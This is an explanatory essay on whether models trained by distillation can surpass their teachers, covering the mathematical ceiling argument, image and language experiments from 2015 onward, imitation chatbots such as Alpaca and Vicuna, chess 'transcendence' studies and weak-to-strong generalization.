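# Whether distilled follower models can surpass their teachers and reach the frontier

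## What distillation is and what surpassing a teacher would mean

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted a small network that kept most of a large one's accuracy and was cheap enough to serve to many users. AI companies still use distillation for that, and some also use it on models they do not own. A follower lab, a developer whose best model usually trails the leaders, can buy access to a stronger model and train its own on the outputs. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through fraudulent accounts.

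A common view is that such copying can bring a follower close to its teacher but never past it, and therefore never to the frontier. The frontier here means the most capable models in existence at a given date, whoever made them. A short mathematical argument supports this view, but how far it applies depends on what else goes into the training and on what counts as surpassing the teacher.

### How a language model learns

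A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that these probabilities improve by some measure.

In the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, raising the probability it assigns to each token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned a lot of language and facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers.

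In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from examples, and the developer rewards the good ones. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a verifier, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer for a sum, can automatically check which attempts are right. Its weakness is that each attempt teaches the model little. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question. The model learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the addition.

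### Three ways to copy a model

A teacher's probabilities carry more information than its answers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The label "cat" alone would leave out that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog. Probability matching, the original form of distillation, trains a student to reproduce all of these probabilities. In a test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 after learning to match the large one's probabilities. With a language model, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

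Output distillation needs only text. The teacher generates answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. Thinking Machines point out that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so with enough text the student is trained toward the same target as if it were trained on the probabilities directly.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

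An outsider with an ordinary paid interface can use only output distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's accusation, notes that such interfaces do not expose the information that probability matching needs. On-policy distillation also fails because the customer receives only discrete text (*SODA*, 2026). That text is incomplete, since companies typically obscure the full reasoning that their models write before an answer, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

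*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes partial workarounds that compare the student's newly generated answers with the teacher's and turn the comparison into a reward. These methods respond to what the student writes, but they score whole answers rather than individual tokens. None of the restrictions apply to an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

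### The ceiling argument

Write $q(a)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $a$ at some point in a text, and $p(a)$ for the student's. Probability matching minimises the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

$H(q)$, the teacher's entropy, measures how spread out the teacher's own probabilities are. Nothing the student does can change it, so training acts only on the second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That quantity is never negative. Since $\log x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$,

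$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\;\le\;\sum_a q(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-1\right)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over the tokens to which the teacher gives some probability. The divergence reaches zero only when $p$ equals $q$ everywhere. On-policy distillation usually minimises the divergence with the two models swapped, and that version too is zero when they behave identically. So the best possible student, by the measure it trains on, is an exact copy.

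This measure does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher assigns the right one a probability of 0.7. A student that also assigns it 0.7 has a divergence of zero. A better student, at 0.9, has a divergence of 0.154, while a student at 0.5, which is no better than chance, has a divergence of 0.082. Training would push the better student back down toward 0.7, and push it harder than it would push the weaker student up.

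The argument has a gap even on its own terms. It identifies the student with the lowest loss, and real students rarely get there. One that falls short of a perfect copy differs from its teacher, and the difference can go either way: the student at 0.9 is a bad copy and a better model. Fang and colleagues accordingly treat fidelity to the teacher and accuracy on the task as separate measurements. What the mathematics does establish is that nothing in the loss *aims* at improvement. To get from there to "a student can at best equal its teacher", one has to assume several more things:

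1. **The teacher is the only signal.** This was false from the start. Hinton and colleagues found that adding a term for the correct labels significantly improved their students. A small network could not match the teacher exactly anyway, and it helped if it erred towards the right answer. A developer who throws out a teacher's wrong answers before fine-tuning has also brought in outside information. Current software makes the choice explicit: LMSYS (2026) describes a training system with one mode driven purely by the teacher, with the task reward set to zero, and another that adds reinforcement learning.
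2. **There is one teacher.** Hinton and colleagues also averaged ten speech-recognition networks and distilled the average into a single one. A single network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly after ordinary training, the average 61.1% and the student 60.8%. That student fell just short of its teacher if the teacher is the committee, and beat the typical member of it.
3. **The student copies the teacher's errors faithfully.** Fang and colleagues warn that a biased teacher pulls the student towards wrong targets. Errors that the teacher makes at random are another matter, because a student may average over them.
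4. **Both models get the same effort at the time of use.** A perfect copy with a hundred tries and a way to recognise success will beat an original that has one try.
5. **Nobody trains the student afterwards.** Reinforcement learning on top of a distilled start has a source of reward that does not pass through the teacher. It also cannot be bought in, since, as Interconnects stresses, the attempts must come from the student itself, and generating them is most of the computing cost.

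The history of the subject since 2015 is largely a series of tests of these assumptions, more or less one at a time.

### One attempt or many

The fourth assumption needs a measure that keeps one attempt apart from many. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, and pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. The standard way of estimating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex. For each problem, draw $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over the problems:

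$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten attempts of which three are right, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. The formula assumes independent attempts at the same prompt. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), some later work ignores this condition.

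The gap between one attempt and many can be very large. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100. But a high pass@100 is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A further-tuned version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

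Pass@k also lets researchers examine the ceiling directly. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) comes close to meeting the argument's assumptions. It uses one teacher (Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters) and students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters from the same family, trained by on-policy distillation with no reward for solving the task and no training afterwards. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's pass@1 when all the models answered directly. When the models reasoned at length first, the figures in the main runs were 76%, 46% and 34%. The students also stayed below a second limit, set by their own performance before distillation, and the training mostly made them more reliable at what they could already do sometimes. In all 27 combinations of training route, size and test, a student's pass@1 after distillation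 was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

I would not read too much into the gap between student and teacher, though. Every student had at most half the teacher's parameters, so either the loss or the lack of capacity could explain it. The small reasoning students also fell short partly because they often reached the correct value but kept writing until they hit the length limit. Song and Zheng also review experiments in which, with student size and training budget fixed, improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse.

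### Better at what, and than which teacher

"The student surpassed its teacher" can mean that the student scored higher on one test, that it is more capable overall, or that it leads the frontier. Reports of students scoring higher on one test are now common. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) lists students that surpassed teachers of their own size, weaker teachers, and several teachers at once.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) is a good example of a student outscoring its teacher. With a modified form of on-policy distillation, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.11% over six tasks, against 73.82% for its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The same student stayed below the teacher under plain on-policy distillation. The student won on four named tests, all of them mathematics competitions. Since at least four of the six tasks are of one type, the average is only limited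 evidence that the student is better in general. The difference in size is also slightly misleading, because the teacher has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the student does. The result has no bearing on whether a student can reach the frontier, because the teacher was far below it.

The same problem arises with much stronger teachers, because their makers release newer models. A follower might train on a model that scores 150 on some capability scale and reach 153. If the teacher's maker has meanwhile released a model that scores 160, the follower has surpassed its teacher but is still seven points behind the new model. A claim to have surpassed "Claude" or "GPT" therefore means little without the version and date.

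For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, a lead that Interconnects attributes in large part to distillation from Opus checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The article argues that it is therefore wrong to say Chinese models "could never pass" American ones, though it calls such an outcome unlikely and dependent on release times. Sonnet's lead is a fair counterexample to "never", but it is weaker evidence about outsiders, since Anthropic has full access to its own teacher and a follower lab does not.

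General superiority is harder to measure than performance on a single test, and two kinds of ranking attempt it. One kind, the aggregate capability index, combines many tests into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method uses whatever results exist to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which places models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the method to computer-science research tasks and defines a task's difficulty as the ability level at which a model passes it half the time. The units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are not percentages, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130.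 The index also covers only the abilities that its tests measure.

In a human-preference ranking, such as the well-known Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The Elo formula, borrowed from chess, turns the votes into points, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The votes reflect qualities that fixed tests miss, such as whether an answer is clear and to the point. But voters also reward tone and layout, and they often cannot check whether a confident answer is true. This matters when comparing a student with its teacher, because the student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

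Public tests have a weakness too, because developers can train towards them. Sometimes the questions leak into the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 programming problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from a single competition site. More often, a developer trains heavily on questions of the same type as the test, which raises the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Interconnects gives no figures for its view that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, or even past it. The most direct check is to compare a model's scores on old public tests with its scores on problems written after its release. If a follower matches the leaders on the old tests but falls behind on the new ones,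 its old scores probably overstate how close it is to the leaders in ability.

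## 2015 to 2023: early students that beat their teachers, and chatbots that only copied style

It is easiest to tell whether a student has beaten its teacher when every test question has a known answer, as in image recognition. By 2018, researchers in that field had trained students that beat teachers of the same size. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small language models on the outputs of OpenAI's chatbots. People rated these copies about as highly as the chatbots they imitated, but the copies did no better on tests of knowledge and programming than before the fine-tuning.

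### Learning from small probabilities

Hinton and colleagues were not trying to beat a teacher. They built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed an ensemble, a group of networks that average their predictions, into one small network. What they added was a way to make the teacher's small probabilities count. A network first computes a raw score $z_a$ for every possible answer $a$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

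$$q(a)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. At that setting, a good digit recogniser might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The difference means that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but both probabilities are too small to affect training much. At a temperature of 20, and counting only these three digits, the same scores become probabilities of 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7. The student learns to match the teacher at the high temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1.

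A student trained this way can learn to recognise a digit that was missing from its training images. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from those images, so the student's only information about 3s was the probability the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because one number in the network, its bias towards answering "3", was too low. When the researchers raised that number, the errors on threes fell to 14, which means the student recognised 98.6% of them. They chose the value using the test itself, which slightly inflates the result.

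A speech recognition network trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of sound frames correctly. When it trained on the same 3% with a teacher's probabilities as targets, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it reached with all the data. But the teacher had trained on the full set, so its probabilities gave the student some information from the other 97%.

These are all examples of catching up. The student of the ten averaged speech networks only tied with them on word errors, which matter more to users than errors on sound frames. Both had an error rate of 10.7%, against 10.9% for a single ordinary network.

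### Students identical to their teachers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) made the student the same size as its teacher. They trained a network on labelled images, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random parameters, to match the first one's probabilities on the same images. The student had no new images or extra parameters, so according to the ceiling argument it should at best have matched its teacher.

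Their main test was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They tried four versions of a design called DenseNet, and each student beat its teacher by between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. One teacher had an error rate of 17.69%, and its student had 16.69%. The smallest student, with about 6 million parameters, made about as many mistakes as the largest teacher, with 50 million.

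The effect was less reliable on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories. Furlanello and colleagues describe the students' error rates there as systematically lower than or equal to the teachers', but in their table three of the eight students did slightly worse. Repeating the procedure, with each student teaching the next, did not lower the error rate every time. One chain went from 17.16% to 16.26%, 16.30% and then 15.5%, while another got worse in its third generation.

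Information about resemblance, which helped the student in the digit experiment, explains only part of the gain here. Furlanello and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the teacher's probabilities except the top one, which destroys the information about resemblance but keeps the teacher's degree of confidence. All four students still beat their teachers, though by less (17.43% error instead of 16.69% in the example above).

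A student could improve even when its teacher was worse than the student trained on labels alone. A DenseNet trained on labels had an error rate of 17.69%, but with a different kind of network as its teacher, one with an error rate of 19.08%, it reached 16.79%.

Furlanello and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, students that learned only from the teacher's probabilities did better than students that also had the true labels (16.69% error against 16.93% for the same DenseNet). The researchers also trained two small language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). The students again beat their teachers, with 68.56 against 71.87 for the larger model and 76.97 against 80.05 for the smaller, but only when they also trained on the words that actually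 came next.

Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the image teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on their training images, while the language models were still far from predicting their training text. A teacher that gets every training image right passes on the true labels along with its probabilities, but a language model is often wrong about the next word, so its student also needs the training text.

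### Why retraining on a model's own outputs can help

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out the mathematics of self-distillation for fitting a curve to noisy points, a simpler case than a neural network. The fit balances closeness to the points against a penalty on roughness. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data.

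The labels of the training points can be thought of as a sum of independent patterns, some smooth and some jagged. Fitting the curve keeps only a fraction of each pattern $k$,

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c},$$

where $d_k$ is large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. A student that trains on the fitted curve instead of the original points applies such a fraction again. Take $c=1$, a smooth pattern with $d=9$ and a jagged one with $d=1$. The teacher keeps 90% of the smooth pattern and 50% of the jagged one. Its student keeps 81% and 25%, and the student's own student 73% and 12.5%. In the full analysis $c$ changes from round to round, but jagged patterns still shrink faster.

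If the noise is mostly jagged and the truth mostly smooth, the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher, without any new information. But retraining also shrinks the smooth pattern, and Mobahi and colleagues proved that after enough rounds the solution collapses to zero. When they retrained neural networks on CIFAR images over many rounds, test accuracy rose and then fell. A developer therefore cannot keep improving a model by retraining it on its own outputs in this way.

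Other theoretical work concerns mislabeled examples. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) interprets the method as averaging labels over examples with similar features. Suppose nine photographs of cats are labeled correctly and a very similar tenth is labeled "dog". The teacher's probabilities for the tenth will lean towards "cat", and the student learns from those probabilities instead of the false label. If all ten were labeled "dog", averaging would not help. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) cites a proof by Das and Sanghavi, for regression and two-way classification, that a student can have a lower test error than its teacher. The theory is less settled for real networks, and *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) still describes the two main explanations, richer labels and less influence from false ones, as plausible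 hypotheses.

### Larger students and new images

Self-distillation improved results on CIFAR-100 by about a point. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google got a larger gain by giving the student things its teacher had lacked. They used ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

Their teacher, a network with 66 million parameters, trained on ImageNet and scored 85.0%. It then labelled images from an internal Google collection of about 300 million. The researchers kept only images that a small network could classify with some confidence and evened out the categories, which left 81 million different images. A student with 480 million parameters trained on both ImageNet and these images. The researchers added noise during training by distorting the images and randomly switching off parts of the network.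 This student scored 87.6%. It then became the teacher of a second student, which scored 88.1%, and a third reached 88.4%.

The larger network scored 85.5% when trained on ImageNet alone, so size by itself accounts for only 0.5 of the 3.4 points. Size probably mattered more in combination with the new images. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with students the same size as their teachers, the gain was only about 0.8 points, although those runs also used fewer unlabelled images per labelled image.

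Xie and colleagues raise the ceiling argument themselves and answer it by pointing to the noise in the student's training. The teacher labels a clean photograph, and the student must produce the same label from a distorted version. A perfect copy of the teacher would sometimes fail at this, because the teacher makes mistakes on distorted images.

Xie and colleagues tested this by removing the noise on the unlabelled images. With a teacher that scored 83.3% and only 1.3 million unlabelled images, a student of the same size scored 83.9% with noise and 83.2% without it. The second score is just below the teacher's, which is about what one would expect from the ceiling argument. With a teacher that scored 84.0% and 130 million images (counting duplicates), the student scored 85.1% with noise and 84.3% without it. The student trained without noise still slightly beat its teacher, and they suggest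 that the randomness of ordinary training may have acted as noise.

The 88.4% was two points above the previous record, so for a time a student trained mostly on another model's labels led the field on ImageNet. The method also raised the same large network's score on ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, from 49.6% to 83.7%. But Google owned the teacher, the images and the computers. The student passed its teacher because it had more data and more capacity, and a follower lab would have to supply both itself.

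### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, researchers could download Meta's LLaMA family of base models, while ChatGPT was available only as a service. The cheapest way to make a LLaMA model behave like a chatbot was to fine-tune it on a chatbot's outputs.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on another model's output for under $600. The teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model similar to ChatGPT. Given 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples, it generated 52,000 more. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's without knowing which were which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and the teacher's in 89.

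Taori and colleagues warned that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity, and that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) trained a larger LLaMA model, with 13 billion parameters, on about 70,000 real conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. The training cost around $300. LMSYS reported that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, but added in a footnote that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". The 90% figure spread more widely than the footnote, and many people in the industry came to believe that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

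### What the raters missed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

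The researchers were surprised, and turned to tests with fixed answers: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for short facts; and the 164 programming problems that OpenAI had written for Codex. On every one of them, imitating ChatGPT broadly left the scores flat or lowered them, and more imitation data did not help. The scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself got 31, were as follows:

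| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA base model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation on similar questions only | 22 | 27 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment. ChatGPT generated 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on ten examples. Training the larger base model on these closed almost two thirds of its gap with ChatGPT, so imitation can transfer more than style when the training data closely resembles the task. But the ten examples came from the benchmark's own validation set, so some of the gain may reflect practice at that type of question.

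Broad imitation did transfer ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time, so the copy had little room left to improve on this measure. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

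Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. The researchers had also left programming out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not review it reliably, so the raters never saw one of the copies' weak areas. Using GPT-4 as a judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones. This is a good reason to distrust the 90% figure for Vicuna.

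Training on a better model's answers can make a student worse at facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the tests. They also endorse a more general explanation, which they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others. On this view, a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its main training, and a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. If ChatGPT correctly names the author of an obscure book that the student knows nothing about, training the student to give the same answer also trains it to produce a confident name when it doesn't know one.

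Larger base models did help, steadily raising both scores and ratings. The researchers concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models instead of imitating closed models. Their imitation dataset was on the order of a thousand times smaller than a base model's training data, and they thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an imitation dataset much closer in size to that training data.

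Gudibande and colleagues also state that imitation models are "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. Their experiments give little evidence for or against this, because no imitation model came close enough to ChatGPT on the factual tests to approach such a limit. They used only supervised fine-tuning and simple data collection, as they acknowledge, and their largest imitation model had 13 billion parameters. They add that a developer whose base model is as good as a competitor's can easily copy the competitor's persona and behaviour. A follower lab with a strong base model is therefore in a much better position than the imitation models in this experiment were.

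Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, kept the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model but changed the training data. Its developers had ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain their answers step by step, and trained the student on several million of these explanations. They reported that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, but remained well behind GPT-4. Training on explanations seems to have recovered some of the reasoning ability that training on plain conversations had not, although Orca also had far more data than the earlier copies.

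### Why the chatbots failed where the image students succeeded

The image students learned from true labels as well as from a teacher. Xie and colleagues kept the labelled ImageNet photographs in the training data throughout. The best CIFAR-100 students did not see the true labels, but their teachers had fitted those labels almost perfectly and passed them on. Alpaca and Vicuna, by contrast, learned from text that OpenAI's models had written, whether or not it was correct.

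The amount of new data differed just as much. The users' prompts were new material in the same sense as Google's unlabelled photographs, but the chatbots' imitation data was a tiny fraction of what LLaMA had trained on, whereas Google's 81 million new images were about sixty times the size of ImageNet.

The chatbots also started much further behind their teachers than the born-again networks did. A born-again network had the same design and training images as its teacher, so a small correction was enough to put it ahead. LLaMA contained far less knowledge than ChatGPT, and training on tens of thousands of conversations could not make up the difference. The chatbots' failure is good evidence that a small amount of a teacher's text cannot replace a strong base model, but weak evidence that a student cannot surpass its teacher. Later developers started from stronger base models, checked the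 teacher's answers before training on them and, from January 2025, trained on full reasoning traces.

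## From 2023: how a model can exceed the supervisor it learns from

The chatbot copies of 2023 learned from teachers with far more knowledge. Other researchers have since studied students with weak or error-prone teachers, and many of those students outperformed their teachers.

How far a student can improve on its teacher depends a lot on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. A random error, such as a slip in a sum, follows no pattern and may not happen on the next attempt. A systematic error, such as always giving Tanzania's former capital as the current one, recurs on the same sort of question. Students can shed random errors fairly easily, but they tend to copy systematic ones.

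### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform every person whose behaviour it learned from. They begin with a version of the ceiling argument. Suppose $k$ chess players contribute equally to the training data, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A perfect student learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$. If it draws its moves from them, its expected score $R$ is the average of the players' scores:

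$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the student cannot beat the best player.

A student can outperform its teacher by sampling its moves at a low temperature. Hinton and colleagues used a high temperature to bring out small probabilities. A temperature below 1 suppresses them, because it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a teacher picks the best move 60% of the time and each of four other moves 10% of the time. A student that samples from an exact copy of these probabilities is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it is right $0.36/(0.36+4\times0.01)=90\%$ of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any teacher that sometimes picks an answer uniformly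 at random and otherwise gives the best one.

Lowering the temperature makes the student worse than the teacher when the teacher's most common move is wrong. Suppose that in another position the teacher plays a tempting mistake 50% of the time, the best move 30%, and two other moves 10% each. An exact copy of the teacher plays the best move 30% of the time, a student at a temperature of 0.5 plays it 25% of the time, and a student that always picks the most likely move never plays it. If a game contained only these two types of position, always picking the most likely move would still beat the teacher on average as long as fewer than 57% of positions were of this second type.

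To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating. The model learned to continue the written record of a game character by character, without being given the board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels.

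At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the first. At the normal temperature, neither outperformed the best players in its training data. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. That fits the idea that weak players often lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

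A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. With only three models, this remains a hypothesis. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), adds two other ways a model can exceed its sources, skill selection and skill generalization, and again finds that diverse data helps.

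Zhang and colleagues claim only that the model removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it could find solutions beyond a human expert. The student's advantage can also disappear when the teacher is itself a language model, because the owner can lower the teacher's temperature, which human players cannot do to themselves. In the 60% example, the teacher would then be right every time, and the student would only match it. Lowering the temperature also does not fix mistakes that one model makes consistently, even if they are accidents of its particular training run. Averaging over several teachers can remove some of those.

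### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reversed the usual arrangement and had small models teach large ones. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used the small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor.

They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. First they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, and it then labelled a fresh set of examples. Next they fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers, which shows what it can do with good teaching. The main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

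$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{large model with correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the large model with correct answers 90%, and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. The students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
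| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task is called reward modelling, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks. First training the large model on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

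In chess, the base models had already trained on games by players rated 1800 or higher. After fine-tuning, some students of very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than before, so the teaching had made them worse even if they still outperformed the teacher. Using a chain of teachers, each somewhat larger than the one before, worked better than taking a single large step.

Burns and colleagues got the biggest improvement on the language tasks by training the student on a mix of the teacher's label and the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. If a weak teacher gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being right, the student's prediction rounds to yes, and that prediction has a weight of 0.75, the student trains towards $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to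 nearly 80%. It helped little, or did some harm, when the two models were close in size. The method also relied on half the answers in each dataset being right, which has no obvious counterpart when a model writes free text.

Burns and colleagues describe this as eliciting knowledge, meaning that the student learns from the weak labels which task to do but gets the ability to do it from its main training. They warn that the results may be too optimistic, because the main training probably included questions much like those in the tests. An image experiment partly addresses this concern. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image network that scored 56.6%. The student was a simple classifier on top of a newer network whose main training included no category labels. The student scored 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap.

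### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited labels, a student trained only to fit its teacher would copy it perfectly and recover none of the gap. There were signs of this even within one pass through the labels, when the accuracy of students much larger than their teachers often rose and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

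Burns and colleagues also varied the type of error while keeping the number of errors fixed. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. One set of teachers could use only part of this representation, while their students could use all of it and so could reproduce everything their teachers did. These students barely improved on their teachers. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, and students trained on these did much better than the labels. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of one of the original teachers, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, returning to roughly that teacher's accuracy before the flips.

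Scattered errors average out, as with the cat photograph labelled "dog", because similar examples with correct labels outnumber them. But if the wrong labels all fall on the longest questions, the student can learn to get long questions wrong.

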